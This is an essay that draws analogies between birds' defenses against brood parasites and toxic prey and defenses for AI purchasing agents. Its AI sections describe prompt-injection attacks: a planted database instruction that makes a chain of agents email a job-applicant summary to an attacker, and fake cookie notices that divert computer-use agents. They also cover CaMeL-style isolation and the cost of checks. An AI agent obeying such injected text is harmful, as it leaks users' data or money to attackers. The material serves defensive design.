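The African cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of the fork-tailed drongo. Drongo eggs range from white to reddish-brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched, and the cuckoo's eggs cover the same range. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) asked whether egg signatures still protect a host against such a good mimic.

They first measured the mimicry. According to a model of how drongos see color, a drongo should not be able to tell the background color of the average cuckoo egg from that of the average drongo egg. A statistical classifier using five measures of color and pattern assigned 65.0 percent of cuckoo eggs and 67.1 percent of drongo eggs to the right species, not much better than guessing. A drongo that rejected all eggs with a particular feature would therefore do badly. But a female drongo lays one type of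 egg all her life, and she only has to judge whether an egg is hers.

In 114 nests, Lund and colleagues replaced one egg with an egg from another drongo, as a stand-in for a cuckoo's. The drongos rejected 76 of these eggs and accepted 38. The researchers had chosen similar-looking eggs where they could, because random ones would have produced too few acceptances to analyze. Drongos should therefore reject more than two thirds of randomly chosen foreign eggs. They also sometimes mistakenly rejected their own eggs. In four nests, one of the drongo's own eggs disappeared while the foreign one stayed, and in two nests both disappeared.

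A distance that combined five measures of pattern predicted rejection best, and better than any single trait. This fits a mimic whose flaws vary from nest to nest. For example, a cuckoo egg may have too many spots for one nest and too little contrast for another.

Lund and colleagues then paired random cuckoo eggs with random drongo eggs 1,000 times and used the distance to predict what the drongo would do. In this simulation, drongos rejected 93.7 percent of the cuckoo eggs. The researchers also simulated a population in which every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo laid the average cuckoo egg. The predicted rejection rate fell to 35.9 percent, so most of the protection came from the variety among females' eggs. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers had only 28 cuckoo eggs, but the comparison is more reliable because both simulations used the same eggs.

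If an African cuckoo lays 20 eggs a year, drongos should accept 1.26 of them on average. Only about a fifth of drongo nests survive to fledging, which leaves roughly one young cuckoo every four years. By the same kind of estimate, a common cuckoo in Europe produces more than five young a year. Researchers still found cuckoo eggs in 17.3 percent of drongo nests, so an effective signature can make each attempt much less likely to succeed without making attempts rare.

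### Six kinds of egg

Drongo eggs include intermediates between the main types, but the eggs of the zitting cisticola, a small warbler that also breeds in Zambia, fall into six separate types. The background is blue or white, and the markings are small speckles or large blotches, either pale or dark, though no female lays eggs with dark blotches. The cuckoo finch lays eggs in cisticola nests that imitate these types.

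Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, swapped eggs between nests of the same species in four hosts of the cuckoo finch. Zitting cisticolas rejected 51 of 52 eggs that differed from their own in at least one of the three features, and accepted 35 of 38 that differed in none. Overall they accepted 40 percent of the foreign eggs, but the experiment was unusually hard for them because the eggs available on the day matched the host's type in 42 percent of trials, compared with about 17 percent if eggs were chosen at random from six equally common types.

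The researchers corrected for this by applying each species' rejection behavior to random pairings with real cuckoo finch eggs. The estimated miss rate was 15.2 percent for zitting cisticolas and 34.7 percent for tawny-flanked prinias, whose eggs vary continuously. Zitting cisticolas also made fewer false alarms, throwing out one of their own eggs in one of the 90 trials. Their estimated false alarm rate, 11.0 percent, was the lowest of the four species, but only slightly below the croaking cisticola's.

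Such a result seems to break the rule that fewer misses mean more false alarms. Dixit and colleagues explored it by simulating two populations with the same amount of variation in a trait. The trait followed a bell curve in one population and had two separate peaks in the other. A female who tolerates larger differences throws out fewer of her own eggs. Under the bell curve, every increase in tolerance also makes her accept more foreign eggs. With two peaks, hardly any eggs lie in the gap between them, so she can become considerably more tolerant with few extra misses, which rise steeply only when her tolerance extends to the other peak.

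A female can do still better by ignoring small differences and rejecting only eggs of another type. Suppose there are k equally common types and each female always lays the same one. She then never rejects her own eggs. If the parasite lays in nests at random, a parasitic egg of any one type matches the host's eggs in one nest out of k, so the rate of misses is 1/k. With six types that is 16.7 percent, close to the estimate for the cisticolas. Three types would give 33.3 percent, slightly below the prinias' 34.7 percent, with no false alarms.

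The threshold then hardly matters. An egg of the wrong type cannot be the female's own, so L is infinite and she should reject it however rare parasites are. An egg of the right type has L = 1/k. All thresholds above 1/k therefore lead to the same decisions, so she does not need a good estimate of the base rate.

This works only if the types are about equally common. If half of all females laid white eggs with dark speckles, a parasite that laid the same kind would succeed in half the nests. Laying a random mixture of types doesn't help the parasite, because each egg still matches only one nest in k.

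Dixit and colleagues compared only four species, so they cannot rule out that something else about zitting cisticolas explains their low error rates. The types also may not last. When parasites copy the existing types, a female who lays an intermediate egg has an advantage, and if many females lay such eggs, the gaps between types fill in.

Variety among hosts' eggs protects drongos and cisticolas largely because a female cuckoo cannot inspect a clutch and then lay an egg to match. People who plant deceptive pages usually can inspect the original, and they can copy a shop's logo, layout and writing style in minutes. Even a distinctive visible signature is therefore weak protection on the web.

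### A call learned in the egg

The Australian superb fairy-wren's signature is a sound that her young must learn. *Embryonic learning of vocal passwords in superb fairy-wrens reveals intruder cuckoo nestlings* (Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues, 2012) shows that females call to their eggs, and that the nestlings' begging calls later include key elements of their mother's call. To separate learning from inheritance, the researchers moved eggs between nests. The nestlings' calls resembled those of their foster mothers more than those of their genetic mothers. The calls of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo nestlings resembled the wrens' calls least. When the researchers played recordings at nests, parents responded more to the begging of young hatched there than to that of other wren or cuckoo nestlings.

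The call works as a shared secret between parents and their chicks. *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk* (Kleindorfer, Evans and colleagues, 2013) reports that parents use its presence or absence to decide whether to feed a brood or abandon it. A cuckoo embryo in the nest can hear the call too, but it has less time to learn it. The University of Pennsylvania's *Forging a New Link* reports that wren embryos hear the call for five days and cuckoo embryos for only two, and that cuckoos could get around the defense by laying earlier or learning faster. The defense is also far from complete. According to National Geographic's *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks*, earlier research found that only 40 percent of fairy-wrens abandon a nest with a cuckoo in it.

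### How language models learn to separate instructions from data

An AI agent has to recognize its user's instructions much as a drongo has to recognize her own eggs. In an ordinary agent, the office's request and the sellers' pages enter the same context, and developers rely on training and on marks around outside text to keep them apart. A program can choose a random marker for each task, which a page's writer cannot know in advance. The marker shows where the outside text begins and ends, but only training makes the model disregard orders inside that text.

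Learned separation is a matter of degree. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that it cannot be perfect when a model represents instructions and data the same way and has no enforced boundary between them. Such a model cannot reliably identify where a piece of text came from. Outside text also enters the computation that selects its next action, and no finite amount of training covers every way of phrasing an order. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current methods as best-effort heuristics and leaves open whether anyone can build a practical language model that provably separates instructions from data.

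The proof rules out a perfect defense, but it doesn't establish how often attacks succeed, which varies greatly between models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 949 prompt-injection cases each, using the MultiAgentDojo test. With only the models' own defenses, 36.1 percent of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Only 1.5 percent succeeded against the newer Claude Fable 5, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5.

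A model that resists every prepared attack in a test may still be vulnerable to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers adapted their methods and had some success against every leading model.

### Fixing the source of instructions outside the model

Another approach does not rely on the model to judge who is speaking. In 2023 Willison proposed using two language models. The first reads only the user's request and decides what to do. The second reads outside text but has no tools. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues turned this idea into a working system called CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning).

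For the coffee machine, CaMeL would work roughly as follows. The first model reads the office's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a short program. The program searches for machines, asks the second model to extract the name, price, rating and seller from each page, discards machines above $200, and pays the seller of the best-rated one. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The first model never sees the pages, so if one contains a hidden order to email the office's card number to a stranger, the order cannot add an email step to the program.

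An attacker could still change the values that the program handles, for example by giving a false seller's account as the payment destination. CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against the designers' rules and allows or refuses the action. The office could have a rule that payments go only to accounts on its own list of sellers.

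Only text from the user can now set the program's steps, no matter how closely text from a page imitates the user's style. An instruction either comes from the user or doesn't, so the interpreter has no borderline cases to resolve, just as a cisticola has none when it sorts eggs by type.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that use tools, while completing a comparable number of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to groups of cooperating agents and found that the average attack success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.2 percent when every agent used CaMeL.

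All the remaining successful attacks crossed from one agent to another. In the researchers' example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague named Julie. One agent fetches the records from a database, where an attacker has planted an instruction. A coordinating agent puts the summary into a message to a third agent, which handles email and chat. Each agent follows its own rules, but the third treats the whole message as its user's request, including text that was untrusted in the first two. It sends the summary to Julie and also emails it to the attacker.

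Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. To prevent it, they give agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction channel. With this change, no attack in the test succeeded.

The guarantee also depends on how well the interpreter tracks the labels. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a page contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the value stays "no" and may keep its trusted label, even though the page's content determined it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss such dependencies and that their own version has the same fault.

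### Tasks that a fixed plan cannot complete

CaMeL's first model has to plan without seeing what the agent will find. In a test of multi-step industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels between agents lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average.

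Most of the failures happened because the program could not respond to something new. An ordinary agent that finds a coffee machine out of stock might follow a link to another branch of the shop, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. In other cases, one agent could not find the requested data and returned data for a nearby date or a different machine, and the program continued as if the request had been met.

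Planning in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the first model write a plan with branches for whatever might appear. These plans averaged 41.1 tool calls, against 4.9 in AgentDojo, and about half of their steps were alternatives that a given run never used. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the restriction, the restricted version completed 28 percent at the first attempt and 57 percent at least once in five attempts, though an office would have to recognize which attempt had worked. Foerster and colleagues still find the result encouraging, because many tasks that seem to require constant observation turned out to be predictable, and they expect further gains as models get better at planning.

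Some tasks require an agent to choose an action based on outside text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of reading an email and adding a meeting to the calendar if the email asks for one. CaMeL has the user approve the action. But an attacker can try to mislead the user as well, and people who must approve many actions stop reading the requests carefully. The paper says that nobody has a principled account of which such tasks designers can secure, and calls this the deepest open problem in the area.

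Other designs restrict the agent less. *SPIDES* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent that, depending on the model, completed 92.0 to 98.7 percent of tasks in which the right action depended on a page's content. It did better than a system whose agent could not inspect isolated values at all. The result shows that an agent can complete such tasks under strong isolation, but with only 15 of them tested, it is little evidence of how many kinds of task an agent could still do.

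### Signed messages

CaMeL separates the user from everyone else. An agent that deals with other companies' agents also has to tell them apart, which it can do with digital signatures. The sender has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the secret key to compute a signature specific to each message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the message. If someone alters even one character of the message, the check fails.

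Digital signatures avoid the weaknesses of the egg and the call. An impostor who sees a signature can't use it on a different message. A signature also proves that the sender has the secret key without revealing it, whereas a fairy-wren nestling reveals its password each time it begs. The number of possible keys corresponds to the number of egg types, k, and is too large for an attacker to guess the right one in practice. An attacker can still resend an old message with its signature, so messages also need a date or a serial number.

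Consistency matters here as it does in a clutch, because a signature protects receivers from impostors only if the real sender uses it almost every time. Suppose a shop signs 99 percent of its messages and impostors can sign none. By the same calculation that gives L for an egg, an unsigned message in the shop's name is then 100 times more likely to come from a given impostor than from the shop. If the shop signs only half its messages, the ratio drops to 2, and an agent that rejects unsigned messages turns away half of the shop's real messages.

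A thief who steals the secret key can sign anything. Signatures also rest on hardness assumptions, which hold that no one can solve certain mathematical problems in a feasible time. Long experience supports these assumptions, but nobody has proved most of them. Rainbow, a signature scheme that cryptographers proposed in 2005, is an example of how such an assumption can fail. By 2020 it was one of three finalists for a US standard for signatures that would withstand quantum computers.

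In 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens described an attack on the Rainbow signature scheme in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. The attack computed the secret key from the public key in about 53 hours on an ordinary laptop, for keys proposed for the lowest security level. The US standards agency did not select Rainbow.

Checking a cryptographic signature gives a definite answer only while the assumption behind it holds. If that assumption fails, every signature that relies on it weakens at once. Designers can prepare by making it easy for agents to switch to a different scheme. Prinias have also had to keep changing their egg signatures, and their eggs now look different from those of fifty years ago.

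### Authentic messages with false content

A signature shows who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it is true. A drongo needs to know only whose egg it is. The source is also most of what the purchasing agent needs to know about an instruction, because it should obey only the office. Knowing the source helps much less in judging a claim about a coffee machine. The people who invented the Apollo-9 fitness tracker, for example, could have signed all of its fabricated reviews with their own valid keys.

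A trusted sender can also pass on a stranger's words. In the job applicant example, the coordinating agent could have signed its message, and the signature would have been valid even though the message contained the attacker's instruction. A well-known shop's page may include reviews that anyone can write, as about half of the top-ranked pages in Luo and Chen's product searches did. If the shop signs the whole page, its signature also covers the reviews. An agent that relies on the shop's name therefore needs the shop to mark its own statements and its customers' separately.

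False data can affect even an agent that ignores every instruction it reads. Foerster and colleagues placed fake cookie notices inside advertisements. The agent's plan included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site while still following its plan. The researchers tried two defenses, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking other models for a second opinion, but versions of their attacks got past both. *SPIDES* tested false data separately from injected instructions. Between 43.3 and 63.3 percent of the false-data attacks succeeded against one system in its comparison, though the test had only six such scenarios.

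A false rating could do similar damage in the purchasing agent's case. CaMeL's program would compare the ratings exactly as planned and choose the wrong machine. A rule that limits payments to approved sellers would keep the money from a fraudster, but the office would still get a bad coffee machine. If the office had asked only for a recommendation, there would be no payment to block. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* notes that controls on actions do nothing about a misleading summary, and CaMeL's designers explicitly left that problem aside.

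## Birds that taste suspicious prey: when to pay for a check

A signature can show an agent who made a claim, but the agent usually has to test the claim to find out whether it is true. Testing takes time or effort and is sometimes risky, so an agent that tested everything would waste much of its work. Insect-eating birds make a similar choice many times a day. A bird that meets a brightly colored insect can swallow it, leave it alone, or taste it first.

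### Warning colors and the animals that fake them

Many toxic animals are conspicuous. Alfred Wallace suggested to Charles Darwin in the 1860s that bright caterpillars use their colors to warn predators that they are toxic. Some predators avoid such colors from birth, and others learn what they mean. Thompson and Portugal (2025), in *Don't You Know That I'm Toxic?*, studied this learning in wild birds in the United Kingdom. They put out pastry caterpillars, some green and some black and yellow. At first all of them were palatable, and neither color survived better. After the researchers added bitter quinine to the black-and-yellow caterpillars, birds attacked those less often than the green ones.

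Once predators avoid a color, a harmless species can gain protection by having it too. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, as in flies with wasp-like bands. Cheating also occurs within defended species. An automimic is a palatable member of an otherwise unpalatable species. It has the same colors as the others without the burden of being toxic.

Prey with real warning colors is dangerous to eat, while its mimics are good food. A bird fooled by a mimic misses a meal, but it may poison itself if it ignores warning colors. For the purchasing agent, as for a reed warbler with a cuckoo's egg in its nest, the fake is the harmful one. The same reasoning about checks applies in both situations, because it depends only on how likely accepting something is to do harm.

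Mimics make a warning signal less reliable. *Birds select for higher mimetic accuracy* reports an experiment with pictures of ants and ant-like spiders. Birds that had learned the ants were unpalatable became more likely to attack them again after a day of encountering palatable mimics, especially if all the ants they had seen were the same color.

### How much a bird can tell by looking

Few mimics copy every feature, so a bird can sometimes avoid the risk of tasting by looking more closely. *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested wild great tits with printed insects that ranged in appearance from fly to wasp. The birds learned to tell flies from wasps and could even pick out mimics that were 75 percent wasp. They used color and size more than shape and pattern, so a mimic with the right color and size could still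 fool them with a less accurate shape or pattern.

When the researchers offered a mixture that was harder to sort, the birds discriminated less, which Taylor and colleagues attribute to motivation. If they are right, careful looking is itself a check that takes effort, and a bird may not make that effort even when it could tell two insects apart. Careful looking doesn't help against automimics, because they look like any other member of their species.

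### Handling the prey with care

In 1994 the biologist Tim Guilford proposed that a warning color can work as a "go-slow" signal. A predator that sees the color can pick the animal up gently, taste it, and drop it if it is bitter. Guilford predicted that predators would do this most where colors are unreliable.

The idea also addressed a puzzle about automimics. Since the color protects them even though they don't carry toxins, they should become more common until it no longer indicates toxicity. But a predator that tastes prey before swallowing eats the palatable individuals and drops the bitter ones, often alive.

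Gamberale-Stille and Guilford (2004), in *Automimicry destabilizes aposematism*, tested the idea with domestic chicks. The chicks could eat brown crumbs, which were always palatable, or green crumbs, which were either palatable or made bitter with quinine. Depending on the treatment, none, a small share, a larger share or all of the green crumbs were palatable. The chicks' sampling changed with this share, and they could tell bitter crumbs from palatable ones of the same color by tasting them. The researchers concluded that warning colors may last only because they fail to deter some predators.

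Other factors had confounded earlier tests of whether birds use taste to decide which prey to reject. Skelhorn and Rowe (2006) removed those factors and found that birds can reject prey based solely on how much defensive chemical each one contains.

*Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* (He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on wild birds in twelve public parks, six in subtropical Nanning, China, and six in Kyoto, Japan, where winters are colder. For four days the researchers put out untreated mealworms so that birds would find the sites. For the next four days they put out mealworms on pink or yellow plastic squares. One color marked controls, which contained only injected water. The other marked a mixture of bitter mealworms, which contained quinine, and harmless mimics, which contained water. In each city, the six parks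 had mimic shares of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent. The researchers put out 4,800 mealworms of the mixed color and 4,800 controls in total.

After two hours, He and colleagues collected what was left and counted a mealworm as rejected if a bird had clearly attacked it but left part behind. Birds rejected 11 percent of the mixed mealworms in Nanning and 14 percent in Kyoto, compared with 1 and 5.5 percent of the controls. In both cities, rejection was highest where mimics made up 40 or 60 percent of the mixture. They had predicted this, because a bird is least able to guess what an individual mealworm contains when about half are bitter. They note that the chicks in the 2004 experiment had also rejected more of the crumbs they attacked when half of the green ones were palatable than when a quarter were.

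The peak in the middle is weaker evidence than it looks, because rejections could peak there even if birds tasted just as readily at every mixture. Suppose birds always tasted the mealworms they attacked and rejected the bitter ones. They would reject few where nearly all were bitter, because they would learn to stay away, and few where nearly all were harmless, because there would be few bitter ones to reject. The results from Nanning fit this explanation, since the share of attacked mealworms that birds rejected fell steadily as mimics became more common.

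The Kyoto results are better evidence for Guilford's prediction. Birds there attacked almost all the mealworms, even where most were bitter, and the share of attacked mealworms they rejected was still highest where the mix of bitter and palatable ones was intermediate. Where nearly all were bitter, the birds seem to have eaten them anyway, perhaps because the cold made them hungrier. But each mixture appeared in only one park per city, so differences between parks could also have contributed to this pattern.

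Tasting can become less risky with practice. In *Increasingly cautious sampling, not the black colouration of unpalatable prey*, Kaczmarski, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2023) gave 18 goldfish toxic toad tadpoles in two three-hour trials, ten minutes apart. The fish attacked as often in the second trial as in the first, but held each tadpole in their mouths for less time. The researchers think the fish had learned to taste more quickly. The second trial used new tadpoles, so repeated injuries had not made them more toxic. However, the fish might also have already taken in as much toxin as they could tolerate.

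The fish killed 13 tadpoles while checking them, ten in the first trial and three in the second, although they ate only one. A check can therefore harm honest senders as well as the receiver.

### When taste is a poor guide

Tasting protects a bird only if the bitter prey are also the toxic ones. Marples, Speed and Thomas (2018), in *An individual-based profitability spectrum for understanding interactions between predators and their prey*, argue that biologists have often confused toxicity with unpalatability. A toxic chemical harms the animal that eats it, while an unpalatable one tastes bad. Quinine is both, which makes it convenient for experiments but hides the difference.

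The seven-spot ladybird is bitter and very toxic to blue tits, which avoid it. The two-spot ladybird is also bitter, but from a different chemical that doesn't harm blue tits, and they regularly feed it to their chicks. The two-spot may therefore mimic the seven-spot's taste. A bird that relied on taste alone would reject both. Marples and colleagues found no other documented case of a species that is bitter but harmless, though they add that hardly anyone has looked. Toxic prey that taste of nothing are more dangerous, because a bird that tastes them would accept them.

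A bird can learn which bitter prey are toxic only by eating some toxic ones, as Øistein Holen pointed out in a 2013 paper, *Disentangling taste and toxicity in aposematic prey*. The downsides of a check therefore include the harm the bird suffers while learning what the results mean.

### When a check pays

The costs from the threshold rule can also show when a check is worthwhile. As before, accepting loses q × M on average and rejecting loses (1 − q) × F, where q is now the probability that accepting something will do harm. A perfect check always leads to the right decision, so it loses only its own cost, c. It is the best choice when

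c < q × M and c < (1 − q) × F

Suppose F = 1, M = 50 and c = 0.1. The first condition holds when q is above 0.1 / 50, or 0.002. The second holds when 1 − q is above 0.1, which means q is below 0.9. The receiver should therefore check when the probability of harm is between 0.2 and 90 percent, accept without checking when it is lower, and reject without checking when it is higher.

Checking reduces losses most when accepting and rejecting would lose the same amount on average, which happens at q = F / (F + M). With these numbers, that is 1/51, or about 2 percent. Accepting or rejecting then loses about 0.98, while checking loses 0.1. This is the acceptance threshold from the earlier rule, so a receiver should be most willing to check when q is close to that threshold.

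This differs from the prediction that He and colleagues tested, which was that birds would taste most when half the prey are bitter, because the outcome is then hardest to predict. By the calculation above, tasting helps most at one half only if eating a bitter mealworm is as bad for a bird as missing a harmless one. That may be roughly true of mealworms with a little quinine. If some of the prey could kill the bird, it should be most willing to taste when nearly all of them are harmless, as long as tasting is safe.

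F and M also depend on the animal's condition. *Learning about aposematic prey* (Skelhorn, Halpin and Rowe, 2016) describes experiments with starlings that had already learned which mealworms were toxic. The birds ate more of the toxic ones when their fat reserves were low, the air was cold or other food was less nutritious, all of which make missing a meal worse for the bird. They ate fewer when their bodies already contained toxin, which makes further toxin more harmful.

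A predator that tastes an unfamiliar insect also learns something about every similar insect it meets later. Skelhorn and colleagues discuss the idea that predators therefore consider how likely they are to meet that kind of prey again. In the example, a check that settles 20 encounters is worthwhile when q is above 0.0001, instead of 0.002 for a check that settles only one. An agent could likewise check a seller once and reuse the result for later purchases, as long as the seller's page doesn't change.

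### Imperfect checks

No real check is perfect. Suppose it detects a share h of harmful things and wrongly rejects a share f of good ones. The average loss from checking is then

c + q × (1 − h) × M + (1 − q) × f × F

With F = 1, M = 50 and c = 0.1 as before, a check that detects 90 percent of harmful things and wrongly rejects 5 percent of good ones is worthwhile when q is between about 0.003 and 0.14. The lower limit has hardly moved, but the upper limit has fallen from 0.90 to 0.14 because one harmful thing in ten still gets through and causes a loss of 50. If the check detected 99 percent of harmful things, the upper limit would be about 0.59.

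An unreliable check is least useful where deception is common. A receiver that expects a lot of deception does better to reject everything than to check everything, unless the check is very good. Even a check that takes no effort and carries no risk is useless if the receiver would do the same thing whatever the result.

### Checks for a purchasing agent

The purchasing agent could test a seller in several ways. It could check a claim against a source that the seller did not provide, such as a company register or a testing body's website. It could have a second model read the page and judge whether the offer is genuine. It could also ask someone in the office. If the product is software, such as an add-on for the agent, the agent could run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to real files, accounts or money.

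The table below compares three of these checks. It assumes that a fraud costs the office $200 and giving up an honest offer costs $10. The costs and error rates of the checks are invented to show how the calculation works. The last three columns give the average loss per offer when 1, 10 or 25 percent of offers are fraudulent.

| Policy | Cost of check | Frauds caught | Honest offers rejected | Loss at 1% | Loss at 10% | Loss at 25% |
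|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay without checking | none | 0% | 0% | $2.00 | $20.00 | $50.00 |
| Refuse without checking | none | 100% | 100% | $9.90 | $9.00 | $7.50 |
| Second model | $0.02 | 70% | 5% | $1.12 | $6.47 | $15.40 |
| Independent lookup | $0.10 | 90% | 5% | $0.80 | $2.55 | $5.48 |
| Ask a person | $2.00 | 95% | 2% | $2.30 | $3.18 | $4.65 |

The lookup is the best single choice when 1 or 10 percent of offers are fraudulent, and asking a person is best when 25 percent are. At 25 percent, the second model does worse than refusing every offer, because it misses three frauds in ten. The price of an automatic check matters less than one might expect. At 1 percent fraud, the lookup loses $0.80, of which $0.10 is its price and about $0.50 comes from rejecting honest offers.

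Combining checks can be better still. A bird looks first, tastes only if it is unsure, and swallows last. At 1 percent fraud, the agent could run the lookup on every offer and ask a person only about those that fail. If the two checks make independent errors, the average loss falls to about $0.52, and the person judges about 6 offers in 100.

A person who is asked less often is also less likely to approve requests without reading them, the danger that *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* pointed out. Suppose someone who has to approve every purchase catches only half the frauds. If each answer still takes $2.00 worth of time, the loss at 25 percent fraud rises from $4.65 to about $27, far worse than refusing to buy.

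In shopping tests by Bi and colleagues, a simpler measure, a cautionary prompt, reduced how often agents were fooled by 12 to 14 percentage points but used 24.5 percent more text. Suppose the extra text costs two cents and a bad recommendation costs $200. The prompt then saves at least $24 on average for each question with planted pages, so it pays for itself if more than about one question in 1,200 has them. This estimate leaves out the prompt's small effect on answers from clean pages.

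### Choosing what to check

Birds adjust their tasting to how reliable the prey's colors have been, but language models do not consistently adjust their checking in a similar way. In Shah and Ozgur's tests, GPT-5 barely searched more when a false article misled it. In the shopping tests, the cautious agents checked well-supported fakes no more often than crude ones.

One reason may be that a bird finds out quickly when it is wrong. A bitter mealworm tastes bad at once, and after a few the bird knows roughly how common they are. An agent that recommends a nonexistent coffee machine gets no such immediate feedback. The office may discover the mistake weeks later and never tell the agent. Designers may therefore have to give the agent an estimate of q, or write rules about when it must check.

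*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) describes an experiment that used rules of this kind. One agent, a trader, proposed financial trades to another, a risk manager, which approved or rejected them. Both ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The trader could attach up to four claims in a fixed format, for example that the risk was within the agreed limit, and the risk manager could check some of them at random. The risk manager could approve a trade without a check if the reported figures were well within the limits. It rejected trades that were close to the limits and had no checkable claims.

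About half of the trades were close to the limits but complied with them. Without checkable claims, approvals of these trades collapsed, so the risk manager's caution produced mostly false alarms. With the claims, approvals recovered, and the rate of bad approvals stayed low at every level of checking that Bańka and Chudziak tried. The experiment therefore shows little about how much each additional check contributes. It more clearly suggests that receivers can make checks easier by requiring claims in a form that software can test. A purchasing agent could insist on an exact model number, a total price and a company registration number, and pass over sellers that offer only descriptions.

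Random checks offer limited protection when a single mistake is expensive. Suppose each proposal contains four claims, one of them false, and the receiver audits half of all proposals by testing one claim at random. It catches the false claim in one case out of eight. That may be enough to deter a sender who would lose a lot if caught, but a fraudster who can return under a new name loses little. The agent should therefore check every time before paying $200 to an unknown seller.

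### Safe doses

Tasting works as a check only because a bird can detect a toxin at a lower dose than would injure it. A bird that nips a toxic insect usually takes in too little toxin to do serious harm, but enough to tell that the insect is toxic.

A language model can't safely sample a small amount of suspicious text, because a single sentence can contain a complete prompt injection and the model has to read the sentence to judge it. If the purchasing agent inspects a suspicious page while it has the office's card details and a payment tool, the check itself exposes the agent to the attack. Each additional page it opens to verify the first gives an attacker another chance, because the attacker can guess what a careful buyer will search for and plant pages that appear in those searches.

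Designers can create something like a safe dose by removing the checker's ability to act, as in Willison's proposal for a second model without tools. The checker should also have no access to secrets, and should return only an answer from a fixed list, such as "consistent" or "inconsistent", or a number that ordinary software compares with a limit. If it could write freely, it might copy the attacker's instruction into its report, where the purchasing agent would read it. With these restrictions, the worst a hostile page can do through the checker is cause a wrong answer.

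A wrong answer can still be very harmful. If the text on a page misleads the checker into answering "consistent", the page passes the test, just as a toxic but tasteless insect would pass a bird's. Where possible, the check should not involve reading the seller's text. Ordinary software can look up a registration number or compare a payee's account with a list, and the wording on the page cannot change how it does this.

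Sandboxes have the same weakness as taste. They protect the office during a trial, but someone can write a program that does nothing harmful for a week, or until it finds a real payment account. A clean trial is then weak evidence of what the program will do after installation.

### When the deceiver also controls the evidence

The two-spot ladybird may be protected because it tastes the way a predator expects toxic prey to taste. Deceivers on the web can also fake the results of checks. In tests by Chen and colleagues, false claims were much more persuasive when apparently independent sources agreed with them, but the attacker had written all of those sources.

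Suppose that one in three fraudsters controls the source the agent consults for the independent lookup in the table. The lookup then catches 60 percent of frauds instead of 90. At 10 percent fraud, the agent's average loss rises from $2.55 to $8.55, only slightly less than the $9.00 it would lose by refusing every offer. The agent would see no sign of the change, because the lookup would take as long as before and its results would look just as convincing.

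The number of sources is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a check is. Ten reviews that one person could have written are little better evidence than one. An agent learns more from a single source that the seller cannot add to or change, such as the office's own records of past purchases or a register that verifies the companies it lists. It should reach that source through an address it already has rather than a link on the seller's page.

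A second model is only partly independent. It reads the same page, and if its training data was similar, the same tricks may deceive it, as sometimes happened with the second opinions in the tests by Foerster and colleagues.

The same problem can affect a person's confirmation. If the purchasing agent writes the summary that the person reads, a deceptive page may have influenced the summary, and a fraudulent seller may appear as a well-reviewed shop with a good price. The payment program can avoid this by building the confirmation request from its own data, showing the amount, the receiving account and whether the office has paid that account before.

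## Splitfins and sea lampreys: signals that exploit a built-in bias

A sensory trap triggers a response that the receiver already has for another purpose, so the receiver has less reason for doubt than a bird has when it tastes an insect. Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses*, give several examples from courtship. Male lyrebirds imitate alarm calls, which keeps females from leaving. Males of the fish *Corynopoma riisei* have ant-like ornaments on their gill covers, and females respond to them as they would to food.

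Such traps exist because animals recognize most things by a few features. A fish that eats insect larvae may respond to anything yellow, worm-sized and quivering. As long as nearly everything with those features is food, responding is correct under the threshold rule, and a fish that waited for more evidence would lose meals. A male that develops the same features triggers the same response.

A sensory trap need not harm the receiver. Male fiddler crabs build structures beside their burrows, and females crossing open ground run to these structures for cover, as they would to any upright object. This brings the male a visitor and also shelters the female from predators. Such a signal is deceptive under the functional definition only if the response goes against her interest.

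### The yellow band of the splitfins

Splitfins are small freshwater fish that live mainly in central Mexico. In some species, males have a yellow band at the end of the tail. When the tail moves, the band resembles a damselfly larva, which splitfins eat.

In 2005 two biologists at Mexico's national university compared six splitfin species. Their index of how conspicuous the males' band is ranged from 0.39 in a species with no real band to 7.96 in *Ameca splendens*, where a black stripe makes the yellow stand out.

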